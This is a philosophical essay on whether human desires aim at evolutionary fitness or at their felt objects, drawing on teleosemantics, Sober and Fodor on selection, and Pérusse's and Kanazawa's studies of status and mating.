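# Do human desires aim at evolutionary fitness or at what people feel they want?

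## Desire, satisfaction and biological function

A desire is a mental state with an object, the thing wanted, such as a drink of water, a promotion or a friend's recovery. Philosophers disagree about what gives a desire its object. Teleosemantic theories hold that what a mental state is about depends on functions, either the state's own or those of the systems that make and use it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), proponents usually take an item's function to be whatever natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. Human desires such as a craving for cake pose a problem for this idea.

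The craving leads a person to eat something sweet, and the sugar gives her energy. In the simplest version of the story, extra energy helped her distant ancestors survive and raise offspring, who carried more copies of the genes behind the craving into the next generation. If any link in this chain had regularly failed, the craving might never have spread. Which link is the craving for? The person will say she wants cake, and what she takes herself to want is the felt object of her desire. Judged by its evolutionary history, the craving seems to be for a later link, the energy or even the spread of the genes.

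### What it takes to fulfil a desire

The satisfaction condition of a desire is the state of affairs that must come about for the desire to be fulfilled. Philosophers also call it the desire's object or content. Everyday reports of desires tend to leave it vague. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Nora wants tea. She might own a cup of tea soon without drinking it, own one someday, drink one soon or drink one someday, and presumably only drinking one soon would give her what she wants. Even that may be too loose, since Nora could fairly protest if the tea turned out to be very stale or laced with arsenic. (Some philosophers hold that a desire for tea is simply for tea, not for any state of affairs involving it. Most theories take the other view, and the question about cake arises on either.)

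Beliefs have truth conditions, much as desires have satisfaction conditions. A belief is true if the world is as the belief represents it, and that state of affairs is its truth condition. A belief is usually compared to a declarative sentence, which is true if it matches the world, and a desire to an imperative, which is fulfilled when the world comes to match it. How literally to take this comparison is disputed, but it brings out one difference. If there is no cake in the cupboard, the belief that there is some is mistaken, while the wish that there were some is merely unfulfilled.

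A desire can end without being fulfilled. Bad news, sleep or nausea, for example, can end a craving for cake in someone who has not eaten any. A desire can also outlast its fulfilment. A man who has lost touch with a sick friend may go on wanting her to recover long after she is well. Her recovery fulfils his desire although he never hears of it and feels no relief. The rule in *Desire's Own Reasons* is that a desire for x needs only x to satisfy it, with no condition on what the person feels. So the contentment that follows a slice of cake does not settle what the craving was for, since a pill that produced the same contentment would also end the craving, and few people would conclude that they had wanted the pill.

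Fulfilment is also distinct from benefit. A diabetic who wants a second slice of cake and eats it has got what she wanted, even if it harms her health. Some philosophers tie the two together through the desire-satisfaction theory of welfare, which Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, states as the view that something is good for a person to the extent that she desires it. Barrett's paper addresses a familiar difficulty for that theory, that many of the things a person desires seem to lie outside her own welfare. For example, a parent may want a child to win an award purely for the child's sake. According to *Desire-fulfillment theory*, welfare economists first treated the satisfaction of preferences as a sign of well-being and later as what well-being consists in. Anyone who holds such a view needs a separate account of what people's desires aim at before working out what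 is good for them.

### Function as selected effect

A heart reliably pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Doctors find the sound very useful, but it is only a side effect, while pumping is the heart's function. Ancestral hearts helped their owners live and reproduce by pumping blood, which explains why hearts exist today. The sound played no part in keeping hearts in existence. On this account, which philosophers call etiological because it concerns causes, a trait's function is a selected effect, meaning an effect that explains why natural selection kept traits of that type. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga gives the example of kidneys, whose function is to filter waste from the blood because selection favoured them for doing so.

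In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a more general definition that did not mention selection, on which the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a counterexample that Wright came to accept. A man grips an electrified pole, and the current that runs through him prevents him from letting go. The current results from the grip and the grip persists because of the current, so Wright's definition implies that the grip's function is to let electricity through him. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, who later developed teleosemantics, avoided such cases by requiring that selection explain why the item is there. On Neander's 1991 definition, which is the most exact, an item's function is to do whatever items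 of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused natural selection to favour the genes that produce the item.

Because the definition depends on the history of a whole type, a particular item can have a function that it fails to perform. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why it counts as defective and not merely as a different sort of gland. If a thing's function were whatever it is now disposed to do, the damaged gland would have lost its function, and nothing would be wrong with it. A trait can even have a function that it rarely performs. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, as Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics*, but fertilisation is still their function because the rare successes kept sperm in existence. To say that a trait is "supposed" to do something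 means only that it has that function in this historical sense. Defenders of the account regard such norms as descriptive, and they accept that a function alone does not imply anything about what anyone ought to do.

Two refinements matter for desires. First, several philosophers tie function to recent selection, because a penguin's flippers descend from forelimbs that selection once favoured for flight, but flight is not their function now. Second, functions may come from selection within one lifetime as well as from natural selection over generations, as when a pigeon learns to press a bar because pressing it brings food. Papineau (1993), in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a chapter of his book *Philosophical Naturalism*, uses the pigeon to show that a desire can have a biological purpose without being innate. He also takes selection to have favoured the ability to form a type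 of desire, so the theory does not have to claim that selection favoured a craving for cake among people who had no cake.

One rival to the etiological account is the systemic theory, which defines a part's function as whatever it contributes to the workings of the larger system under study, regardless of the part's history. Etiological theorists object that this leaves malfunction unexplained. Some supporters of the systemic theory reply that biology does not need the concept, but teleosemantics can hardly give it up, because it uses malfunction to explain how thoughts can be false.

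### Fitness and two kinds of explanation

Fitness is expected success in passing on genes. The word "expected" matters because luck also affects how many descendants a creature leaves. If one of two equally healthy foragers dies in a rockfall before having children, the accident does not show that she was less fit. Fitness also includes the help a creature gives its relatives in reproducing, since they are likely to carry copies of the same genes. An aunt who feeds her sister's children can raise her own fitness while having no children herself. Biologists call this wider measure inclusive fitness, and Neander's definition uses it.

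A single act of eating can be explained in two ways. A proximate explanation of why a woman ate some cake cites the mechanism at work in her at the time. She was hungry, smelled the cake, craved something sweet and believed there was cake in the kitchen. An ultimate explanation cites the selection that produced that mechanism. Here it would be that ancestors with a taste for sweet food tended to leave more descendants than those without one. Each explanation can be complete of its kind, so accepting one gives no reason to reject the other.

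The proximate and ultimate explanations of a heart are easy to distinguish. Selection explains why there are hearts, and the heart pumps without anything in it that is directed at descendants. The two explanations are harder to distinguish for a craving, because the proximate mechanism is itself directed at something, and the ultimate explanation can look like a deeper account of what it is directed at. Papineau distinguishes them in the human case. Natural selection presumably favours whatever leads to what he calls "the bequest of genes", but the decision-making system it produced in humans picks the action most likely to satisfy the desires a person already has, for such things as warmth, sex and chocolate ice-cream, rather than the action most likely to pass on genes. This description treats the short-term goals as what the desires aim at, which is one of the positions in dispute.

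### The basic idea of teleosemantics

Sentences have meanings because speakers connect them with certain thoughts. That explanation cannot extend to the thoughts themselves. If a thought had meaning only because another thought interpreted it, Papineau observes, a regress would follow, so some states must have a meaning that does not derive from other states. Naturalists, who want an account of the mind consistent with the natural sciences, have to explain how a pattern of brain activity could have such a meaning. Their explanation cannot rely on meaning, interpretation or purpose in the ordinary sense, or it will assume what it was meant to explain.

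A theory that explains what mental states are about by their causes and effects has to say which causes and effects count. If a belief were about whatever causes it, no belief could be mistaken. For example, a plastic ice-cream can cause someone to believe that there is an ice-cream on the table. That belief would then be about ice-creams or plastic imitations, so it would be true. Similarly, if a desire were about whatever it brings about, a craving for cake would also be a craving for the crumbs on the carpet and the toothache that sometimes follows.

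Teleosemantics explains the content of desires and beliefs by their biological function. In Papineau's 1993 formulation, a desire's satisfaction condition is the effect the desire has the biological purpose of producing, and a belief's truth condition is the condition the belief has the biological purpose of accompanying. Crumbs are not part of a desire's satisfaction condition because they contributed nothing to anyone's ancestors' reproductive success. Error, like malfunction, is possible because a state can have a function even when it does not perform it.

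Animal signals show how this works for truth. Vervet monkeys in Kenya have distinct alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and they look up when they hear the eagle call. Papineau imagines monkeys so jumpy that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of their eagle calls. The call would still mean that there is an eagle, because looking up at a cloud is wasted effort and only the occasions with a real eagle helped keep the practice of calling and looking up going. Most of the calls would therefore be false, whereas a theory based on causes would have to count clouds as part of what the call means. Desires can fail in their function too, much as a damaged gland does, as when a craving leads someone to bite into a wax cake.

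Biological functions do not presuppose meaning. A computer trackpad's function depends on what its designers intended, but biological functions come from natural selection, which involves no designer. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* says teleological theories appeal because biological function is a respectable scientific property and not a semantic one. Artiga and *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* both trace the approach to two works of 1984, Millikan's book *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* and Papineau's article *Representation and explanation*. Papineau argued that an account of what beliefs represent must consider the purposes of the parts of the cognitive mechanism as well as its structure. Jerry Fodor also devised a theory of this type, but he soon repudiated it and became one of the programme's most persistent critics.

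The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* acknowledge that most of the work since then has concerned states that resemble beliefs, and the literature on desires is smaller. Teleological theories identify a desire's object as the effect for which selection kept the desire. This rule is hard to apply because a desire such as the craving for cake has a chain of effects that all helped to keep it in existence. Philosophers call this difficulty functional indeterminacy, and PhilPapers ranks it as the main objection to these theories.

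A craving for cake could have at least three objects. The first is fitness itself, in which case a person who eats the cake but gains no reproductive benefit has not got what she craved. The second is a benefit that sweet food brought her ancestors, such as energy. A cake made with a calorie-free sweetener would then leave the craving unfulfilled, however much she enjoyed it. The third is the cake she feels she wants, in which case eating it is enough.

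## The argument that every desire aims at fitness

A short argument concludes that every desire aims at fitness, even though fitness is the furthest of the three candidates from what a person with a craving has in mind. Its premises are the teleosemantic account of desire and a familiar fact about natural selection.

1. A desire's satisfaction condition is the effect that the desire has the function of producing.
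2. A desire has the function of producing whatever effect natural selection favoured it for.
3. Natural selection favours every trait for raising fitness.
4. So nothing satisfies a desire except raised fitness.

Steps 1 and 2 only restate the theory. Step 3 sounds like a truism, and some popular writing about evolution comes close to asserting step 4. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker as writing in 1997 that the mind's ultimate goal, by design, is to maximise the number of copies of the genes that created it.

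The conclusion is very hard to believe. If step 4 is true, a thirsty hermit with no living relatives and no prospect of children cannot get what he wants by drinking water or anything else. Papineau accepts steps 1 and 2 but thinks people's desires aim at things like warmth and ice-cream, so he has to reject step 3, at least in the sense the argument needs.

Step 3 can be read in two ways. It may mean that natural selection favours a trait only if the trait raises fitness, which is close to true by definition. Or it may mean that raising fitness is the trait's function. The argument needs the second, stronger claim, which does not follow from the first. Similarly, a firm may hire people only when they will add to its profits, but one employee's job is to drive a van and another's is to keep the accounts.

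### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced a distinction in 1984 that separates the two senses. He illustrated it with a child's toy, which *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) describes. The toy is a cylinder with three levels separated by two layers with holes, and the holes in the upper layer are larger. A child puts small red balls, medium-sized blue balls and large yellow balls in at the top and shakes the toy. The red balls end up at the bottom, the blue ones in the middle and the yellow ones at the top.

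Every ball at the bottom is both red and small, so there has been selection of red balls and of small balls. But the balls got there because they were small, so there has been selection for smallness and not for redness. A larger red ball would have stayed higher up, and a small ball of another colour would have fallen through.

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection for a trait from selection of a trait. A population undergoes selection for a trait when having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. It undergoes selection of a trait when the individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, whatever the reason. In the first definition, the trait is the cause, and better survival and reproduction are the effect. If we replace the trait with "raises survival and reproduction", the definition becomes the empty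 statement that organisms survive and reproduce better because they survive and reproduce better. Similarly, it would be odd to say that the toy selected balls for reaching the bottom, because being selected just means reaching the bottom.

Two desires can raise fitness by the same amount but have different functions. Suppose that members of an ancestral population leave an average of 2.0 surviving offspring each. One inherited variant produces a craving for sweet food. Another produces a fear of heights, which can count here as a desire to keep away from steep drops. Each raises its carriers' average to 2.1, the craving by supplying energy and the fear by preventing falls. Carriers of either variant therefore have a 5 per cent advantage over the rest of the population. If every child had one parent and always inherited its variant, either variant on its own would grow from 1 per cent of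 the population to half of it in about 94 generations.

Someone who knew only the numbers of offspring could not tell the craving for sugar from the fear of heights, but a change of surroundings would separate them. In flat country only the craving would still bring an advantage, and if the local fruit lost its sugar, only the fear would. Selection favoured the craving because it helped people get energy and the fear because it reduced falls. Both spread because they raised fitness, but that does not yet identify the function of either.

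A defender of step 3 can try to use the counterfactual test herself. She can say that a craving that supplied energy without raising fitness would not have spread, but one that raised fitness without supplying energy would have. She can then conclude, by the same reasoning that picked out smallness over redness, that selection favoured the craving because it raised fitness, not because it supplied energy.

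Artiga reports that Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths constructed an argument of this form in 1995 to show that something is wrong with it. Their example is a polar bear's thick coat, which is both warm and heavy. Comparing warmth with weight gives the sensible result that selection favoured the coat for warmth. Comparing warmth with raising fitness gives the absurd result that selection did not favour the coat for warmth. Goode and Griffiths conclude that the test applies only to properties at the same level of explanation, such as red and blue, and not to pairs such as red and being coloured.

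Artiga agrees that the result is absurd but rejects this diagnosis. The two pairs are not alike, because nothing can be red without being coloured, whereas a coat can be warm without raising fitness. He thinks the mistake is using the test to choose between two causes, when it can only separate causes from things that made no difference. The toy supports his view. A small ball that jammed would not have reached the bottom, and a large ball that somehow got through would have, but nobody infers that size made no difference.

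Artiga counts raising fitness among the causes of selection, though he notes that philosophers of biology dispute what kind of property fitness is. If he is right, fitness is, like energy, one of the effects for which selection favoured the craving, and the charge of emptiness was premature. The argument would still fail, because Step 4 excludes every object except fitness. It therefore needs fitness to be the only effect for which selection favoured the desire, and nothing in Sober's test supports that.

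Learned desires are a further problem for step 3. The theory assigns a learned desire the function that its own history of selection gives it, and the pigeon learned to press its bar because pressing brought food, not offspring. A defender may answer that natural selection favoured the pigeon's ability to learn because learning raised fitness, but that is a fact about the ability rather than the learned desire.

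### If every desire had the same object

If step 3 were true in the strong sense, so that every desire had fitness as its object, desires could not explain what people do. *The Teleological Theory of Representation* sets out the usual pattern of explanation, in which a person desires a result, believes that an action will produce it, and so performs the action. A thirsty man goes to the tap because he wants water, and a hungry man goes to the fridge because he wants food. If both men wanted only greater fitness, their desires would be the same and could not explain why they went to different places.

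The difference would have to come from their beliefs. Papineau imagines "super-rational" creatures for whom this is so. They have no short-term desires and aim only to pass on their genes, so they always choose the action that seems most likely to do that, given their information. Such a creature goes to the tap when it calculates that drinking is the best way to leave descendants. Step 4 would be true of these creatures. But long before anyone had heard of genes, people went to the well because they were thirsty, without calculating how to leave descendants. According to Papineau, humans have many desires because different results suit an organism at different times, and its desires change so that its actions will produce different results. A desire that always had the same object could not serve this purpose.

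Goode and Griffiths raised a similar worry about perception. They argued that if the counterfactual test were sound, a frog hunting flies would represent its prey merely as a fitness-enhancing thing. Artiga points out that the same reasoning would give every representation in nature that content, a conclusion he calls preposterous.

A defender's best reply is that two mental states can have the same content and still produce different behaviour. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, discuss such a case. Fred reads in the morning paper that Mark Twain has died and is only mildly interested. Later the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, a much-loved local eccentric, has died, and Fred is upset. He does not know that Twain and Clemens were the same man. On one account, Fred's two beliefs are true in exactly the same circumstances but affect him differently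 because he uses a different mental symbol in each. A defender of step 4 can likewise say that thirst and hunger both have fitness as their object, but that a lack of water triggers one and a lack of food the other, and that each has its own connections to behaviour.

This reply is consistent, but the Twain case is an exception among Fred's beliefs, most of which differ in content. If all desires had the same content, they would differ only in what triggers them and what they lead to. Their content would explain nothing that people do, and it is hard to see why we should say that thirst has this content rather than some other.

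If every desire aimed at fitness, beliefs would also have the wrong truth conditions. On Papineau's theory, a belief is true in the conditions that guarantee that acting on it will satisfy the desire it serves, provided any other beliefs involved are true. The hermit believes there is water in the tap. If his thirst were a desire for fitness, water in the tap would not guarantee that acting on this belief would satisfy that desire, so the belief could be false even while the water was running.

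Papineau also describes a case in which a desire conflicts with fitness. Selection may have disposed people to believe that they will come through an unavoidable fight unhurt, because those who believed it did not flinch. Cuthbert Coward would much rather stay unscratched than win. He is persuaded that he is safe, so he joins the battle, and he gets hurt. Papineau says the belief did its special biological work by frustrating Cuthbert's desire. That description makes sense only if Cuthbert desired to stay unscratched. If he had desired fitness, spoils that raised his fitness would have fulfilled his desire despite the wound. The evolutionary story is speculative, but even if it is false, the case shows that wanting to avoid injury differs from wanting fitness.

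### A weaker argument

Several traits can serve survival without having the same content, as vervet monkeys' alarm calls show. In the field study that Papineau cites, the monkeys ran into trees at the leopard call and looked down at the snake call. The calls differ in meaning because the right responses differ, even though survival is at stake in both cases.

A similar treatment of desires gives a better argument. Steps 1 and 2 stay the same, but step 3 becomes the claim that natural selection favours a desire because of the particular benefits through which it raised ancestors' fitness. The conclusion is then that only a benefit of that kind satisfies a desire. Sober's distinction does not undermine this version, because selection could favour a trait because it provides energy or reduces falls. The sameness objection does not apply either, since thirst is for water in the body, hunger is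 for nourishment and the fear of heights is for not falling.

The weaker conclusion can still conflict with what people feel. For example, a hospital drip may fully rehydrate a patient whose mouth is still dry and who longs for a drink. If the object of thirst is water in the body, he already has what he wants. He would disagree, but the weaker argument gives a reason to think he could be wrong.

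The weaker argument does not settle which benefit a desire aims at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with Neander's example of an antelope gene that alters the shape of haemoglobin, so that the blood takes up more oxygen. This lets the antelopes move to higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. Better food makes them more resistant to disease, more vigorous in escaping predators and more attractive to mates, and so more likely to survive and reproduce. All of these effects helped the gene to spread, so selection favoured the gene for all of them. The chain of effects from a craving for sweet food has the same structure. It includes eating the food as well as getting energy from it, so the weaker argument does not by itself rule out an object close to what people feel they want.

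Goode and Griffiths call this "a genuine indeterminacy but a harmless one". They think each description suits a different branch of biology. Population geneticists can treat a trait as being for fitness, while ecologists treat it as being for a certain kind of food. Artiga replies that what a creature represents would then depend on the interests of whoever is studying it. The same objection applies to desires. If the object of a woman's desire for cake depends on who is studying her, biological function has not explained what she wants.

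The weaker argument also covers fewer desires than the original was meant to. The Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who wants to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars, wearing two carrots for horns. Probably nobody has had this desire before, so selection cannot have favoured it. Selection also cannot have favoured a desire for rain tomorrow for bringing rain, since wanting rain does nothing to bring it. Papineau can say that such desires get their content from their parts. The concepts of dancing and trees would first acquire content from their role in older beliefs and desires, and could then be combined in new ways. Supporters of the theory would still have to explain why some desires get their content from their own history and others from their parts. Until they do, the argument is most convincing for old and widespread desires such as hunger, thirst and the craving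 for sweet food.

### Effects that always occurred together

Both arguments rely on step 2, which assumes there is a fact about which of a trait's effects led selection to favour it. Fodor denies that there is any such fact when two effects have always occurred together. Suppose that whenever human ancestors ate honey or ripe fruit, they got both energy and sticky fingers. Those with the craving got more of both than those without it, and left more offspring. It would fit these facts equally well if selection favoured the craving because it led to energy or because it led to sticky fingers.

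The natural response is that a craving would still have spread if it had brought energy but left the fingers clean. Fodor asks what could make such a claim true, since the situation it describes never occurred. He considers two possible answers, an agent's intentions and laws of nature.

Fodor illustrates intentions with a grandmother who breeds zinnias for the market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices also have the most elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price because that is what she has in mind. She would still choose the best sellers if they had short roots. Natural selection is not an agent, so it has no intentions. General laws about which traits win competitions with which others could take the place of intentions, but Fodor thinks there are no such laws, because the value of a trait depends so heavily on circumstances. Being green is useful against a green background,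 but if the camouflage also hides a creature from possible mates, it may do more harm than good. He concludes that the theory of natural selection cannot explain how traits come to be distributed as they are.

Sober answers that selection for a trait depends on cause and effect. Energy helped ancestors survive and sticky fingers did not, so selection favoured the craving for energy. Fodor's premises would also imply that biologists can never correctly say, for example, that agricultural pests were selected for resistance to the insecticide DDT. Sober takes this as a reason to reject the premises.

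He also uses Fodor's discussion of the toy against him. In Fodor's version, all the round marbles are red, the square ones are some other colour, and the filter has only round holes. Fodor agrees that the toy sorts for shape, not colour, and attributes this to how its mechanism works. But Fodor gives no good reason why mechanisms in nature should not determine what is selected for in the same way.

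Sober thinks Fodor looks for laws in the wrong form. There is no law that small creatures do better than large ones, because that leaves out the environment. General statements are possible once the environment is included. One example is a model the biologist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. It concerns a population that mates at random and in which sons and daughters take the same resources to rear. If some parents produce equal numbers of each and others produce more daughters, selection will favour producing equal numbers.

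Fodor also argues that traits are selected for in too many ways for there to be laws of selection, just as people get rich in too many ways for there to be a theory of getting rich. Sober grants that selection for equal numbers of sons and daughters has little in common with selection for altruism. But physics has separate laws for gravity and electricity, joined by a single law relating force to acceleration. Evolutionary theory can likewise have separate models of what causes selection, joined by general rules about its effects on a population.

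On effects like sticky fingers, Sober has the stronger argument, since the difference between a cause and something that merely accompanies it is an ordinary fact. Fodor has harder cases, such as the fact that every figure with three straight sides also has three angles, so no history of selection could separate the two properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a two-part reply. If two properties differ in what they can cause, selection can favour a response to one and not to the other. If they do not, then on one plausible view they are the same property, and any difference lies in how the thinker represents it.

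Fodor also raises a difficulty specific to mental states. In the nursery rhyme, Jack goes up the hill to fetch water, falls down and breaks his crown. His desire for water led to the fall, but the fall was no part of what he wanted. Fodor argues that nobody can set it aside as incidental without already knowing what Jack wanted, which is what a history of selection is supposed to explain. Teleosemanticists can reply that the desire's whole history rules out the fall without any appeal to what Jack had in mind. Over many generations, the desire for water regularly led to water, which helped the desire persist, whereas broken crowns did nothing to help it persist.

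Artiga warns, however, against taking the causal reply to Fodor too far. In Sober's toy, the small balls would still end up at the bottom if their colour were changed, so colour made no difference. Sweetness and energy both made a difference. If energy-rich food had not tasted sweet, a craving for sweet things would not have led our ancestors to it, and if sweet food had not supplied energy, eating it would have done them little good. Both were therefore causes, and the test gives no grounds for picking one over the other. Artiga makes this point about the properties of a frog's prey, but it applies equally to the craving.

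Some philosophers try to choose between such causes by asking what would have evolved if they had occurred separately. Perhaps ancestors who found no sugar in fruit would have come to crave whatever else contained it, which would suggest that the craving is for sugar. Artiga objects that the answer depends on irrelevant matters, such as whether the alternative foods were poisonous or too hard to get. Facts about foods that nobody's ancestors ate can hardly determine what a person wants when she wants cake. Sober's distinction therefore rules out sticky fingers as the object of the craving, but not sweetness, energy or the later benefits.

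### A target without content

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that selection gives mental states functions but deny that a function is enough to give a state content. They therefore object to the move from function to satisfaction condition in step 1 of the argument. Mann and Pain quote and answer them.

Hutto and Myin describe inner states that selection has kept because certain features of the world reliably cause them and they tend to produce certain effects. They agree that such a state has a target and can fail, but it may only guide a creature's responses to that target, without representing things as being a certain way. Applied to desire, this would mean that a craving could steer a creature towards sugar without having a satisfaction condition. Hutto and Myin think that real content depends on social practices, so adult human desires could still have content, but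 selection alone would not be its source.

Mann and Pain find two separate demands in the objection. One is that a state with content must be capable of being true or false. Hutto and Myin assume that teleosemantics can offer only a correlation with a function added to it, which they argue does not amount to truth. Mann and Pain reply that some versions of the theory offer more. A tree's rings correlate with its age but cannot misrepresent it, because nothing produces them for use as a sign. By contrast, a dancing honeybee and the bees that watch her evolved together, and her dance guides them to food only if it corresponds to where the food is. If there is no food at the place the dance indicates, the dance is false, and its falsity explains why the watchers fail. Hutto and Myin accept that functions can explain this kind of success and failure. Mann and Pain suspect that the disagreement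 may be only about words unless Hutto and Myin can say what more truth requires.

Hutto and Myin's other demand does go further, because it requires a state with content to present its object in a particular way, as Fred's beliefs present one man either as Twain or as Clemens. Mann and Pain deny that a theory of content has to provide this. Fred's different mental symbols already explain his behaviour without adding anything to what his beliefs are about.

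The reply is more developed for beliefs than for desires, though Mann and Pain note that when a desire and the world don't match, the world has to change. One could extend their account by treating a craving as an instruction to the systems that find and eat food. Its satisfaction condition would be the result that those systems have the function of producing in response. This shows how a function could give a desire a satisfaction condition, but it does not prove that people's desires get theirs this way. It therefore makes step 1 defensible without establishing it.

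It also does not settle the question about cake. Twain and Clemens are the same man, but eating cake and gaining energy are different events, and either can happen without the other, so a difference in mental symbols cannot make them a single object. Someone who holds that the craving is for energy has to show that energy is its object, not just that the person thinks of the same object in another way.

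*The normativity problem* makes a related complaint about functions themselves, claiming that people who specify a function precisely enough to make error possible are tacitly relying on human practices, above all the practice of citing beliefs and desires as reasons for action. This seems too strong where causes settle the matter, as they do with energy and sticky fingers. It is more convincing where several effects were all causes, as with sweetness and energy. The causal history does not determine which one to pick, and someone who picks one may be relying on what people ordinarily say they want.

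## Where ancestral function and felt object come apart

When our ancestors ate ripe fruit, the sweet taste and the energy came together, so they never had to choose between them. Today people can buy a sweetener without calories, have sex without conceiving, or grow up with an unrelated adopted brother. Each case separates what people feel they want, or want to avoid, from the benefit that presumably led selection to favour the feeling. How people behave in these cases is good evidence about how desires work, but it is less clear what it shows about what desires aim at.

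### Carrying out adaptations

Evolutionary psychologists study the mind as a collection of mechanisms shaped by natural selection. Two founders of the field, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, argued in the early 1990s that organisms carry out adaptations and do not pursue fitness as a goal. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce. A woman craves cake because a mechanism makes sweet food attractive to her, whether or not eating it will help her leave descendants. The anthropologist Donald Symons also argued that counting the children people have today cannot show whether a trait is an adaptation, because an adaptation reflects what worked in the past.

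Selection can favour only what offspring can inherit, and Buller points out in *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology* that offspring do not inherit behaviour. Gazelles leap stiff-legged into the air when they spot a predator. A gazelle that never meets a predator never makes the leap, but it has still inherited the disposition to leap and the mechanism responsible. Buller concludes that, strictly speaking, selection favours mechanisms, and that behaviour is what those mechanisms produce in a given environment.

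A mechanism responds to cues that went with some benefit in ancestral surroundings, so if the cue and the benefit separate, behaviour should follow the cue. A creature that had fitness as its goal would follow the benefit instead. It would have no use for artificial sweeteners, and if it were male, it would be eager to donate sperm.

The claim is about how desires produce behaviour, so it does not settle what those desires are for. A mechanism can perform its function without calculating how to do so. A teleosemanticist who thinks the craving for cake is really for energy, or even for fitness, can therefore accept everything Tooby, Cosmides and Symons say about how the craving works.

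Buller and Millikan disagree about which of a mechanism's effects count as its functions, and the question remains open. A mechanism in a chameleon moves pigment around its skin so that the skin matches the background, the animal becomes hard to see, and predators miss it. Millikan holds that the mechanism's functions include saving the chameleon from predators and each earlier step. Buller thinks its only function is to move the pigment. He argues that functions do not pass along a chain of effects, and gives the example of a car. The alternator's function is to keep the battery charged, and the charged battery's function is to turn the starter motor, but turning the starter motor is not the alternator's function, since the alternator does not run until the car has started. On either view, the chameleon carries out an adaptation and has no plan for surviving.

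Tooby and Cosmides (2015), in *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, argue that the mind could not have solved ancestral problems without built-in concepts. Their examples include food, child, mother, kin and predator, but not fitness. If they are right, evolved desires probably concern things like food, but a craving for food could still be a desire to eat it or a desire for the nourishment it brings.

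### Sex and contraception

In most social species, high-ranking males leave more offspring than low-ranking ones, but men in rich countries do not fit this pattern. Daniel Vining, who collected much of the evidence in 1986, called this mismatch the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology. Critics took it as a sign that evolutionary theory does not explain how modern people behave.

Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, answered that researchers were measuring the wrong link in the chain. Before effective contraception, men who had more sex with more partners generally had more children. Selection could therefore have favoured a desire for sex without favouring any desire for offspring. To test this, he estimated how many conceptions a man's sex life would have led to without contraception:

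N = Σ [1 − (1 − p)^Pᵢ]

Here p is the chance of conception from one act of intercourse, Pᵢ is the number of acts with partner i, and the sum runs over all of a man's partners in a given period. The term in square brackets is the chance of at least one conception with that partner. It can't exceed 1, so additional partners add more than additional acts with the same partner. If p is 3 per cent, a hundred acts with one woman give an expected 0.95 conceptions, while ten acts with each of ten women give 2.6.

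Pérusse surveyed 433 French-speaking men in Quebec. Social status had no relation to how many children the men had (a correlation of 0.00 after allowing for age), but it was related to potential conceptions. In his abstract, Pérusse says that status explains "as much as 62%" of the variance in potential conceptions, which is a best case. Kanazawa (2003), in *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, reports that the correlation between the two was 0.16 across the sample, or less than 3 per cent of the variance. Among unmarried men in their thirties it was 0.63, or about 40 per cent, so the 62 per cent must come from a different subgroup or measure.

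Pérusse calls the sample representative in the abstract, but according to Kanazawa it consisted of acquaintances of students at two universities, and some subgroups contained as few as 8 or 14 people. Pérusse also relied on simple correlations within groups of similar age and marital status, so a third factor might explain both status and sexual activity.

Kanazawa repeated the test with the General Social Survey, which interviews a nationally representative sample of American adults. Among 12,084 men, income had a very weak negative correlation with number of children (−0.02). In a regression on 3,181 men that controlled for age, race, marriage and religion, men with higher incomes reported more lifetime sexual partners and more frequent sex. Unmarried men with higher incomes also reported more partners over the past five years, while income made no detectable difference among unmarried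 women.

The replication is much better than the original, but the effect is small. Among unmarried men, an income one standard deviation higher was associated with about 0.09 standard deviations more partners over five years. Kanazawa also infers that richer men would have more children without contraception, which assumes that people would otherwise behave as they do now. Some people would surely be more cautious about casual sex if it were likely to lead to a child.

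The point about desire hardly depends on these correlations. Millions of people want sex and take steps to avoid conceiving. Kanazawa suggests that men's brains, adapted to ancestral conditions, have difficulty comprehending modern contraception. But a man who buys condoms understands what they are for and wants sex anyway, so his desire does not rest on a mistaken belief that sex will make him a father.

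Couples can use contraception without feeling that anything is missing, which suggests that sexual desire aims at sex itself rather than at conception. If it aimed at conception, these couples would be deliberately frustrating it. People often do act against one desire for the sake of another, as dieters do, but dieters stay hungry. This evidence is not decisive, because people can feel content without getting what they desired.

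### Wanting children

Many of the same people later stop using contraception because they want a child. Of all human desires, the desire for a child seems to have the felt object closest to fitness, so it matters whether selection favoured it.

Kanazawa, following Pérusse, thinks that selection gave men a desire for sex instead of a desire for children. Since sex led to children anyway, men who behaved as if sex were the goal left just as many descendants as men who wanted children. This argument shows at most that ancestral men could have reproduced without wanting children, and Kanazawa's regressions don't measure whether anyone wanted them. The argument is also weaker for desires that affect what happens after conception. Parents who wanted a baby may have looked after it better, so selection could have favoured wanting children.

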